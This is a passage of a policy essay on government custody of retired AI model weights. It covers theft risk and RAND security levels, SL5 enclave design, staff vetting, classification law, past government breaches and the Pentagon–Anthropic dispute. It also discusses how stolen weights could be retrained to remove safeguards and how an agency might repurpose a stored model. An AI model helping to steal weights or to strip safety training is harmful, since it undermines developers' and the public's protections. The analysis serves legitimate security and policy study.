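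Delay weakens the law further. Americans filed a record 1.7 million requests in the last fiscal year, and the backlog is the largest ever, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. In Scientific American's *History depends on records that weren't built to last*, Jason Baron, a former director of litigation at NARA, says requesters often wait years for complete responses, and sometimes more than a decade. An agency could therefore run a stored model for years before a requester received a complete response.

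A custodian could avoid much of this by publishing the basic facts without waiting for a request. De Mooy proposes annual unclassified figures on the models the government reviews, how long the reviews take and how they end, with classification reserved for specific technical findings. A weights archive could similarly publish a yearly list of the models it holds, with each model's hash and the number of times anyone opened, copied or ran the model. A thief would learn little from this, and a developer could compare the list with the deposit agreement.

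## Secure storage, security clearances and classification

Deposited weights are more likely to be stolen than released through a freedom-of-information request. A thief who copies them can run the model without its filters or retrain it to ignore its safeguards. According to RAND, an American research organisation, stolen weights give an attacker a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". Nobody can recall a stolen copy, and the custodian may never learn that it exists. The custodian's security therefore has to match the abilities of the likely thieves, the most capable of whom work for governments.

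### Five levels of security

The usual yardstick for model weight security is a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It sets out five security levels (SL), each matched to the strongest attacker the defences should probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
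| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

The levels cover an organisation's staff, buildings and suppliers as well as its computers. The report identified 38 distinct methods of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. A vault with excellent encryption would still fall short of SL3 if one of its administrators could be bribed.

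*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed update and covers the top level, SL5. Government specialists and security staff at frontier developers helped draft its requirements, which are meant to let developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft calls for a network with no outside connection. Inside it, isolated groups of machines called "weight enclaves" hold the weights and run only software that staff have tested and signed.

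The buildings would follow the American standard for rooms used to handle intelligence secrets. People would enter through interlocking doors, the walls would block radio signals that could reveal what the computers are doing, and wireless devices would be banned. Two people with the highest level of trust would have to be present at all times, and two people would have to approve any important operation on the weights. Guards would have to respond to an alarm within five minutes if secret material is out in the open, or within 15 if it is in locked containers.

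Current best practice at frontier developers does not reach SL5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. A custodian that had to meet SL5 would need better security than the companies that supplied the weights.

Only a government can check job applicants against intelligence files, so Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts to rank possible improvements. Partnerships between governments and developers came sixth for importance, and tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights came eighth. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security services to developers and governments, and the paper discloses that its recommendations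 could bring the company business. These findings support government help for whoever keeps the weights, whether that is a government body or the developer.

Most retired models would not need SL5. The draft was written for a developer close to automating AI research. A custodian could guard a newly retired frontier model at SL4 or SL5 and relax the rules once anyone could download an equally capable one.

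The model code and notes deposited with an archive may stay sensitive for longer than the weights, because they could reveal methods that the developer still uses in its products. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five security levels to techniques and design know-how, and identifies 44 ways to steal them. This know-how is spread across code, documents and people's memories, so nobody can secure it as a single file.

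### A sealed copy and a running copy

A sealed copy would be encrypted and kept on drives in a safe, with no network connection and the decryption key stored elsewhere. A thief who stole the drives could not read the weights without the key. The weights are most vulnerable before sealing, when someone could copy them at the developer's offices, on the way to the vault, or while staff test the model on arrival. Because drives fail, the custodian would also want at least two copies in different buildings, each of which would need guarding.

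The encryption has to protect the weights for as long as they must stay secret. A thief who copies the encrypted file in 2027 can keep it for decades and decrypt it if anyone steals the key or breaks the cipher. Re-encrypting the custodian's copy with a stronger method in 2040 would not protect the stolen one.

A model that researchers use is much harder to protect than one kept in storage, because the chips running it need the weights unencrypted. Thiergart and colleagues found security gaps in current commercial chips. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, for example, depend partly on the server's main processor to keep data isolated, and the manufacturers' commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. An archive might have to run an old model on chips that have even weaker protection and no longer get security fixes from the manufacturer.

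One of the draft's better ideas is to limit how fast data can physically leave an enclave. A chatbot's answers are tiny compared with its weights. A line carrying 10,000 bits per second is fast enough for a few people to read the model's answers as it writes them, but an 800-gigabyte file of weights, which contains 6.4 trillion bits, would take about 20 years to leave over that line. The same file would take less than two hours over a gigabit-per-second office connection.

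That limit suits historians who want to question an old chatbot, but it hinders researchers who study how the network works. For a model of Llama 4 Maverick's size, the main internal values for a single token take up about half a megabyte, which would take over six minutes to send out. Researchers would have to do the analysis inside the enclave, where the draft forbids interactive coding, and every script would need testing and signing before it ran. A researcher who usually tries 20 small variations in an afternoon might manage a few in a week.

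A custodian could reduce exposure by keeping the model sealed most of the time, opening it for short research periods, and wiping the machines afterward. A sufficiently dangerous model would still need SL4 or SL5 protection during those periods, but the custodian would not have to maintain that protection year-round.

### What the British government asked for

On 29 January 2026 the UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) asked industry and universities how to protect advanced AI systems. The call came from a joint research programme of DSIT, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, and gave respondents until 28 February. It listed eight areas for possible research:

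- controlled links between systems with different levels of trust
- evidence that machines are running only approved hardware, software and weights
- ways to prevent unauthorised copying of weights
- chips that protect data while using it, with stronger assurance than current ones offer
- cryptography that reduces exposure of the model and its data
- detection of intruders on the fast connections between AI chips
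- better monitoring of whole AI systems
- defences against people who try to extract a model by questioning it

Nearly all of these concern a model that is running. The third and sixth come closest to the problem of weight theft, and the government would have had little reason to ask the public about them if it had already settled on answers. It also asked what upgrades would cost, how much they would slow the machines, and whether operators could add them to existing data centres. So the British bodies best placed to advise an archive on running a frontier model securely were still looking for workable methods in early 2026.

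The government said it might publish a short summary of the responses. None had appeared on the call's page by May 2026, and none seems to have appeared since. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes chips with built-in protection for data in use, urged the government in its *Response to Call for Information* (2026) to move beyond perimeter controls. Such a group would be expected to recommend this, but the SL5 draft points the same way. In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced more AI for cyber defence and planning for serious incidents with AI agents.

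### Who needs a clearance

Vault staff would need security clearances if the weights were classified, and a sensible custodian would probably vet staff to the same standard even if they weren't. The United States has three clearance levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, and requires extra approval for certain intelligence material. Investigators check an applicant's history, finances and foreign contacts, and officials then decide whether to grant the clearance. Even with a clearance, people may see only the classified information they need for their work.

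The UK government's *National security vetting* sets out who needs which check. Security Check (SC) is for people with long-term, frequent and uncontrolled access to SECRET material, and covers criminal, credit and Security Service records. Developed Vetting (DV) is for people with the same kind of access to TOP SECRET material, and adds a full review of their finances, a detailed interview and interviews with referees. The government must formally review a DV clearance after seven years, so the longest-serving staff at a vault operating for 30 years would go through several reviews.

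DV also applies to people who could do as much damage without seeing TOP SECRET papers. A vault administrator who could copy a dangerous model would reasonably fit that description.

Neither the national archives nor the AI security institutes appear to publish how many of their staff hold clearances. NARA must have a fair number, since it stores large quantities of classified paper, but few archivists cleared to handle Cold War files can maintain a cluster of AI chips.

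Engineers with the necessary skills can earn far more elsewhere. AISI has advertised senior technical posts at up to about £145,000 a year, and most US federal employees can't earn much more than $195,000. Experienced engineers at leading developers can make several times as much, including shares. A vault could operate with only two or three such people if ordinary system administrators did the daily work, but losing one would then matter a great deal.

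Citizenship and residence rules further limit who can be cleared. The United States generally grants clearances only to its citizens, though foreigners with rare skills can sometimes get limited access, up to Secret. Britain can clear foreign nationals for many posts, but applicants usually need about five years' residence for Security Check (SC) clearance and ten for Developed Vetting (DV). Someone who helped build a model might therefore not be allowed into the room where a government stores it.

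### How long vetting takes

American figures for clearance times vary because officials measure different things. According to the latest averages from the agency that carries out most federal background investigations, reported by ClearanceJobs, an initial Top Secret clearance for defence contractors' staff takes 243 days, with 20 for preparing the application, 97 for the investigation and 126 for the decision. A Secret clearance takes 197 days.

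The whole process for a Top Secret clearance averaged 205 days across the government in early fiscal 2026, according to Jones's *DCSA Processing Times*, a recruitment site's guide to the official reports. The goal for high-risk posts had been 75 days. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives a figure of 60 days for high-risk cases, but this covers only the investigation, and only the fastest 90% of cases.

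Even these numbers may be wrong. Another guide from the same site, *What DCSA Actually Does*, reports that congressional auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in December 2025 that 86% of agencies' data on vetting times was inaccurate, and a third of it was off by more than 20%. GAO also found that the average time for an initial Top Secret clearance increased from fiscal 2022 to 2025. The Council reports some improvement since, but pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to over 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year. It attributes the rise to alerts about people who already have clearances and to a surge of requests from the military and other agencies.

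About 80% of new workers start on a preliminary decision before their vetting is complete, although only about half of agencies supplied data for that estimate. At a vault, these workers could do training and paperwork. Counting them towards a two-person rule would be unwise, because the rule exists to catch a dishonest colleague and they have not been fully checked.

Britain's vetting agency aims to finish 85% of SC cases within 25 days and 85% of DV cases within 95, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting*. It missed these targets badly after the pandemic, completing only 7% of DV cases on time in April 2022 and 54% that November. In November 2025 the minister Dan Jarvis said the agency was meeting all its targets and credited a programme that had begun in 2023 (Jarvis, 2025, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*). Outsiders can't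 check this in detail, because in April 2026 he declined to give the longest recent waits, saying the information could help adversaries (Jarvis, 2026, *Defence*).

After the vetting agency finishes, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) makes its own decision on each case. ONR's *Developed Vetting (DV) Clearance Applications* (2024) says it aims to do this within a further 95 days, which brings the total to about six months when added to the vetting agency's target. Security Cleared Jobs' *How long does it take to obtain security clearance in the UK?* estimates six to nine months for DV.

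Jarvis (2026) told Parliament in *Public Appointments* that the employing department makes the final decision on clearance, and it can accept a risk against the vetting agency's advice. Peter Mandelson became ambassador to Washington after failing developed vetting, and ministers later said the Foreign Office had not told them he had failed, according to *Cat Little* in Civil Service World. In a May 2026 letter to a parliamentary committee, the head of the civil service confirmed that the government has since suspended the Foreign Office's power to override vetting results. A deposit agreement that required only "cleared" staff would leave a department some room to clear people against the agency's advice.

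### Staffing a small vault

Suppose a vault runs a model day and night, and two cleared people must always be present. A year has 8,760 hours, so the two positions require 17,520 hours of work. One employee works perhaps 1,700 hours a year after holidays, illness and training, so the vault needs 11 cleared employees.

If a fifth of the 11 staff leave each year, the vault loses 2.2 people a year. If it takes 90 days to choose each replacement and another 243 to clear them, every vacancy lasts 333 days, and an average of two posts will be empty at any time (2.2 × 333 ÷ 365). Several people will sometimes leave close together, so the vault also needs some spare staff. The table gives the number of posts it would have to fund to have at least 11 people working on at least nine days in ten, assuming that departures are independent.

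| Yearly turnover | If vetting takes 60 days | If vetting takes 243 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13 posts | 15 posts |
| 30% | 14 posts | 16 posts |

Slow vetting adds two posts at either rate of turnover, and the totals are the same whether vetting takes 243 days or the government-wide average of 205. At $200,000 per post including overheads, 15 posts would cost $3 million a year, excluding the vault's chips. NARA could absorb that more easily than CAISI, whose reported allocation is $10 million.

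A sealed vault is much cheaper to staff. Guards and alarms can protect a locked safe at night, and a team of five cleared people could open it once a year to check the drives. On the same assumptions, one of the five would leave each year and at least one post would be empty about 60% of the time. These vacancies would matter little because the team could postpone an inspection for a month.

The delay matters most when an archive is starting up. An archive that began hiring when a developer went bankrupt would wait about 11 months for its first newly cleared employee, but Character.AI's auction came only seven weeks after its bankruptcy filing in October 2026. To help in such a case, the archive would have to exist already or recruit people who already had clearances. The Performance Accountability Council says moving a cleared worker within the Pentagon takes up to two days. But every defence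 contractor also wants cleared workers, and few such workers know how to run an old language model.

### Whether a deposit makes weights classifiable

An American official cannot simply classify a private company's file. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets four conditions for classifying information:

1. An official with the authority to classify makes the decision.
2. The US government owns the information, controls it, or produced it, or someone else produced it for the government.
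3. The information falls into one of eight categories, which include weapons of mass destruction and scientific or technological matters relating to national security.
4. The official decides that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

Weights held only by their developer normally fail the second condition. Critics of public custody could therefore argue that depositing a model removes the main legal barrier to classifying it.

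The argument works for an outright gift because the government owns the copy, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would probably meet all four conditions. It is weaker for a sealed loan. The order defines "control" as the power of the agency that originated the information, or its successor, to regulate access to it. No agency originated a commercial model, and under a strict loan the developer still decides who may use it. An official might reply that whoever has the only key to the safe regulates access in practice. A court might well accept that, so a developer that relied on the definition would be taking some risk.

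If an agency retrained a borrowed model, the government would have produced the new version and could classify it, whoever owned the original. It could also classify its own test results without classifying the weights.

The last two conditions would keep most retired chatbots from being classified. Officials would have trouble describing the damage from disclosing a model that customers worldwide had used for a year and that open models had since overtaken. The order also forbids classifying information to restrain competition or prevent embarrassment.

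It is unclear how classifying the deposited weights would affect a copy the developer kept. The classification order applies to information rather than to a particular drive, but the developer's copy would be private property, and the developer's employees would not have signed the government's secrecy agreement. The government would probably press the company to accept a contract for classified work. If the company had deleted its copy after the deposit to reduce the risk of theft, the vault would hold the only one.

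Classifying a model that an archive was preserving for the public would shut out nearly all of its intended users. Academic researchers, historians and most of the developer's engineers would lose access, as would AISI unless the US government agreed to share the model. Cleared officials could still use it if their work required it.

The government can restrict access to a model without classifying it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an export-control order requiring Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to comply, as Hendrix (2026) reported in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*. The order applied to models on the company's own systems. The Atomic Energy Act also treats nuclear weapons design information as secret from the moment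 someone creates it, and the government has long interpreted this to include private work. A developer that keeps its weights away from public bodies is therefore only partly protected from secrecy orders.

Britain's classification policy covers all information that the government handles, including what it receives from outside, and has no comparable ownership test. Officials could therefore mark even a borrowed model SECRET.

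### Public bodies as keepers of secrets

The worst precedent is a breach of the clearance system itself. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers, whom American officials linked to China, had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people and the fingerprints of 5.6 million. The records included the forms on which applicants list their debts, relatives and foreign friends. The agency's inspector general had warned about its security for years. A foreign intelligence service could use such files to find employees with access to stored weights whose debts might make them easier to bribe.

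Intelligence agencies have much stronger defences, but people they trusted have still taken secrets. Edward Snowden, a contractor, copied a huge collection of NSA documents in 2013. Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, took secret material home for about two decades before his arrest in 2016. Investigators found around 50 terabytes of data, about as much as 60 copies of an 800-gigabyte model.

Two thefts of hacking tools are more like a theft of model weights, because the tools worked for whoever had them. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools in 2016, and criminals and foreign states used one of them in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017. Also in 2016, Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, stole much of the agency's hacking tools. According to the CIA's internal review, its specialists had shared administrator passwords, and the agency might not have known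 of the loss if WikiLeaks had not published the material in 2017.

Government archives and laboratories have also lost physical drives. In 2000, two hard drives with nuclear weapons data disappeared from a vault at Los Alamos and turned up behind a photocopier. Between October 2008 and March 2009, an external drive with copies of Clinton White House data vanished from NARA's building in College Park, Maryland. It held many Social Security numbers, and NARA offered a reward of up to $50,000 for it. Neither loss required anyone to defeat sophisticated defences. British departments also remain targets of cyber attacks. BriefTea's *Burnham pushes 2027 AI safety deal after DWP cyber attack*, which summarises a BBC report, says MPs heard on 30 November 2026 that attackers had probably used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions.

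NARA's handling of classified paper raises the opposite worry, that an archive may keep records secure but unusable. The Federation of American Scientists' *NSA Records Languish at National Archives for Now* describes about 19,000 folders of NSA files that NARA had taken in, most of them from the 1940s to the 1960s. Researchers couldn't see the files or find out what they were, because the 557-page guide to the collection was also classified. An NSA official estimated that just under a third of the folders were fully unclassified. After the Federation asked, the NSA agreed to release a redacted guide and to consider providing one with future transfers. A weights archive could easily end up with a classified catalogue in the same way.

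A second episode is more troubling because NARA helped to hide it. From the late 1990s, intelligence agencies and the Air Force removed thousands of declassified documents from NARA's open shelves. The historian Matthew Aid noticed that papers he had already copied were missing, and the story became public in early 2006. The Federation of American Scientists' *Archives Declares Moratorium on Reclassification* records that in March the Archivist, Allen Weinstein, halted further withdrawals until NARA had completed an audit.

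The audit counted more than 25,000 withdrawn records and found that about a quarter of those it sampled clearly should have stayed open. NARA had also signed secret agreements with the CIA and the Air Force and promised not to tell researchers why documents were disappearing. Weinstein ended such agreements, but NARA had kept quiet for years under pressure from more powerful agencies. Aid caught the withdrawals because he had his own copies of the records, whereas nobody outside the archive would have a copy of a sealed model to compare.

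### The developers' record

Developers have published much less about their own failures, which makes a fair comparison difficult. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal discussion forum in 2023, and the company did not publicly disclose the breach before The New York Times reported it the next year. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and software to his personal account. Neither case involved a known theft of model weights. But a speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops.

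The two best-known leaks of weights began with copies that developers had given to others. In early 2023 Meta sent the first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted it online for anyone to download. In January 2024 a version of an unreleased Mistral model appeared online, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

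The leaks suggest that a developer should worry more about a running copy that someone else holds than about an encrypted copy in a safe. They are not a basis for predicting what would happen to a sealed copy in a guarded vault, because the recipients had far weaker security than a national laboratory. On this evidence, a government custodian is not obviously safer than a well-run developer for a model that people use every day. The case for a government custodian is stronger for a sealed file that few people touch, provided that someone outside government can check that the file is still there.

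## Whether the state could turn stored models to military or intelligence use

Locks and vetted staff protect stored weights from outsiders, but not from the government that runs the vault. An army might want to use a stored model to help choose targets, or an intelligence agency might want to use it to read citizens' messages, even if the developer had forbidden both. State appropriation is a government's taking or use of a model for its own ends without the developer's free consent. Governments already have some power over models that companies hold, so the risk depends on how much public custody adds to that power.

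### What a government can demand from a developer

The main American power is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes several powers in Title I of the act. The mildest is the priority order, which requires a company to serve the government before its other customers. A developer that received one would still be selling the Pentagon the same product it sells to others. The government regularly uses priority orders, including for software.

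The Act also lets the president make a company accept and perform a contract, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. During the Korean War the government used the allocation power to ration metals such as aluminium and copper. According to James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, presidents have barely used this power since, so its limits are uncertain. A company that wilfully disobeys an order under the Act commits a crime.

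How far these powers reach depends on what the government asks for. It might want a model the developer already supplies, but without the developer's usage rules. The government would argue that the weights are the same and only the contract has changed. The developer would argue that its rules are part of the service, and that regulations normally let a company refuse a buyer who won't accept its regular terms. Rozenshtein considers the question open, though he thinks the broad wording of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

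Forcing a developer to retrain its model to remove the refusals would be harder. A retrained model looks like a new product, and the Defense Production Act doesn't clearly let the government order something a company doesn't make. In 2015 and 2016 the FBI asked judges to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and one magistrate judge refused because Congress had chosen not to grant that authority, though the FBI was relying on a weaker law than the Act. Forced retraining might also breach the First Amendment if judges decided that training a model is a form of expression.

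An agency that wanted a retired model would have to ask the developer to put it back into service or hand over the file. The developer could argue that it no longer supplies the model, since regulations normally let companies reject an order for "an item not supplied". That argument would be weaker from a company that had already installed models on government machines, as OpenAI did at Los Alamos. The government could also try to use the allocation power, since the Act's definition of "materials" includes products and some technical information. No court appears to have decided whether the definition covers a file of weights.

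The Act's second title once gave the government a more direct power, to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. Other laws let the president take over plants that refuse certain military orders, but Congress wrote them with factories in mind. A president who wanted to take a developer's weights outright would need a broad reading of one of these laws or a new law.

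The government can also use the Act to find out which models exist. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Act's information-gathering title to make developers report on their training, their safety tests and who possessed their weights. President Trump rescinded that order, but a later president could use the same title to ask which retired models survive and where they are.

Congress must periodically renew the Defense Production Act. Its annual defence bill extended the Act to 30 September 2026, according to Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). In mid-September, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reported that the Act was due to expire in December. The likely date is 11 December, when the stopgap law that funds the government runs out, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production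 Starts*. Congress seems not to have passed a longer renewal by 5 December. A pending bill, H.R. 7688, would add five years, according to Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

The administration is acting as though the Defense Production Act will continue. It announced in October that it would use the Act to raise fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*. Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026) reported new rules for energy orders in early December. The Act has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in autumn 2025, and Congress revived it both times. The law firm Haynes Boone points out that a lapse wouldn't cancel existing obligations, because the Act preserves contracts made before the lapse.

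A custodian planning for 30 years should therefore assume that some version of the Act will be in force and that its scope may grow. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that administrations of both parties have turned the Act into a general tool of economic intervention by expanding the meaning of national defence.

Britain has a broader emergency power under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Ministers can make regulations to requisition or confiscate property, with or without compensation, when war, terrorism or another emergency threatens serious damage. The regulations lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones, and Parliament can cancel them. Nobody has tested whether "property" here would include a copy of a model.

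### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The contract terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

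In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

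The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, replied that no supplier should have a veto over military decisions. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues more fully that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but shouldn't become embedded in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations, because the people who set the terms of war should be accountable to the public. This is a serious argument whether or not Anthropic's two restrictions were wise.

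The Pentagon also feared that Anthropic might interfere with an operation. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive mission abroad, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, wrote that the question raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood the exchange, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the mission.

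On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the new terms. He said that if the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on the 26th. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two laws.

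Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act but did not issue an order under it. Rozenshtein had already noted that the two threats fit together awkwardly, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that its product was essential. He also thought a credible threat might be enough to make a company give in, but Anthropic did not.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of them, along with the wider bans. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She found no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with an operation. Once the Pentagon or a contractor has installed a Claude model, Anthropic can't access it, alter it, shut it down or see the prompts. The two restrictions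 were "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. By then the government was instead arguing that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged version in future.

A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the law in that case is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that manipulation requires no bad motive, and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. The majority also found no retaliation, because the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing a contract term and not for its opinions. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's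 concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law mentions "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", so she read it as covering deceptive and subversive acts, not restrictions that a supplier announces openly. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the defence secretary's demands and risking being labelled a national security threat.

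On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

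The dispute is useful evidence about custody because the Pentagon already had working copies of Claude. The software gave Anthropic no way to stop the military from using them as it liked, yet the Pentagon spent months trying to change the contract. Either the contract restrained the Pentagon, or the Pentagon thought the consequences of breaking it would be too serious.

Part of that loss would have been access to future versions. The appeals court said the Pentagon can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber", meaning it needs the supplier to keep training new ones. A retired model in an archive will never have a new version, so an agency that misused one would have less to fear from the developer, especially if the agency bought its current models from another company.

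### Export controls, the September order and pending bills

The government can also stop a company from supplying a model, as it did in June 2026 with its export-control order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so such an order can cover a company's own foreign employees. It does not give the government a copy of the model or the right to run it.

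Export controls could still affect where a developer deposits its weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the closed weights of the most powerful models to the list of controlled exports, and the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule. The rule exempted 18 close allies, including Britain. If a similar rule returned, an American developer that wanted to keep a model from the Pentagon could probably store it in Britain without a licence, but would probably need one for most other countries. Depositing the weights with a British public body would, however, give a copy to a government whose own armed forces might want to use it.

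On 29 September 2026 the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the AI industry. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Neither the order nor the accord appears to cover who should keep, surrender or delete weights. Given its preference, the administration seems unlikely to impose a general duty to deposit them, although it threatened compulsion in a particular dispute.

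The closest thing to a rule requiring developers to hand over weights is in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The bill, which doesn't appear to have passed, would make developers of advanced models give the Energy Department whatever it needs for testing, which could include the weights. It would also have the department propose ways to oversee superintelligent AI, including potential nationalisation. The department owns Los Alamos and the other nuclear weapons laboratories, so the agency testing the weights would also have military uses for them.

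### How custody could make appropriation easier

The argument against public custody assumes that an agency will eventually want to use a stored model for a purpose the developer forbids. While the developer has the only copy, it can refuse the agency, go to court or complain in public. Once a public body has a working copy, the agency can ask another part of the same government instead. If that body is less able to refuse than the developer was, depositing the weights has made the forbidden use easier.

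A developer has only a limited ability to refuse. Rozenshtein expects a company facing a Defense Production Act order to comply under protest, because disobedience is a crime, and to ask a judge to suspend the order within days. A company with government customers could also lose a lot of money. Anthropic told the San Francisco court that the measures against it could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. If a developer goes bankrupt, there may be nobody left to object, so that obstacle could disappear even if the weights were never deposited.

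Custody of the weights helps an agency most when it wants to alter the model. An order forcing a developer to retrain its own model would be the hardest kind of demand for the government to defend in court. An agency with the weights, the model code and a few capable engineers could do the retraining itself. It wouldn't have to force anyone to write software or express an opinion, and the company would have no order to challenge.

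A developer that had kept title to the copy could still object, but it might win only money. Under American law, a copyright owner whose work the government uses without permission can sue for compensation but can't get a court order to stop the use. That remedy also depends on whether copyright covers weights, which is unsettled. If the developer had transferred title to the archive, the government would already own the copy, and any complaint by the developer would depend on what the archive had promised.

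How easily the army could get a working model therefore depends largely on the form of the deposit. An archive that holds an encrypted file, without the key or the right to run it, can't supply one on request. The army would first have to find the key holders and persuade or compel them, and they could object much as a developer would. An institute that keeps a model running for tests would only need to create another account or copy a drive. Contract terms, laws and encryption might make either transfer harder.

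Secrecy may be a bigger advantage to the state than legal force. The public knew about Hegseth's ultimatum almost immediately, and within weeks retired officers, former judges and employees of rival companies were filing briefs in court. Two agencies could arrange a transfer under a classified memorandum, with no company to leak it or sue, and if the developer had gone out of business, perhaps only a few officials would ever know about it.

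### Two cases of borrowed records

Civilian agencies have given sensitive material to other parts of government before. In the best-known American case, the US Census Bureau helped the army during the Second World War. The law had required census answers about individuals to stay confidential. In March 1942, less than four months after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Congress passed the Second War Powers Act, which let the Commerce Department share those answers with other agencies for the war effort.

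The bureau gave the army counts of Japanese Americans for areas as small as city blocks, which helped the army plan the removal of about 120,000 people from the West Coast. The counts included no names, so the bureau didn't need the new law to provide them. In 2007 the researchers Margo Anderson and William Seltzer published evidence that the bureau had also released information about individuals, which it had denied for decades. In August 1943, after a reported threat against President Roosevelt, the Treasury asked for details of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The bureau supplied 79 names and addresses within about a week.

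Congress quickly removed the legal protection, and the bureau's director had been willing to help even before the law changed. In January 1942 he told an advisory committee that he would help the defence authorities check on individuals if they found people missing. A custodian of weights would start in a weaker position because no comparable statute protects a deposited model, so an agency that wanted one might not need a new law.

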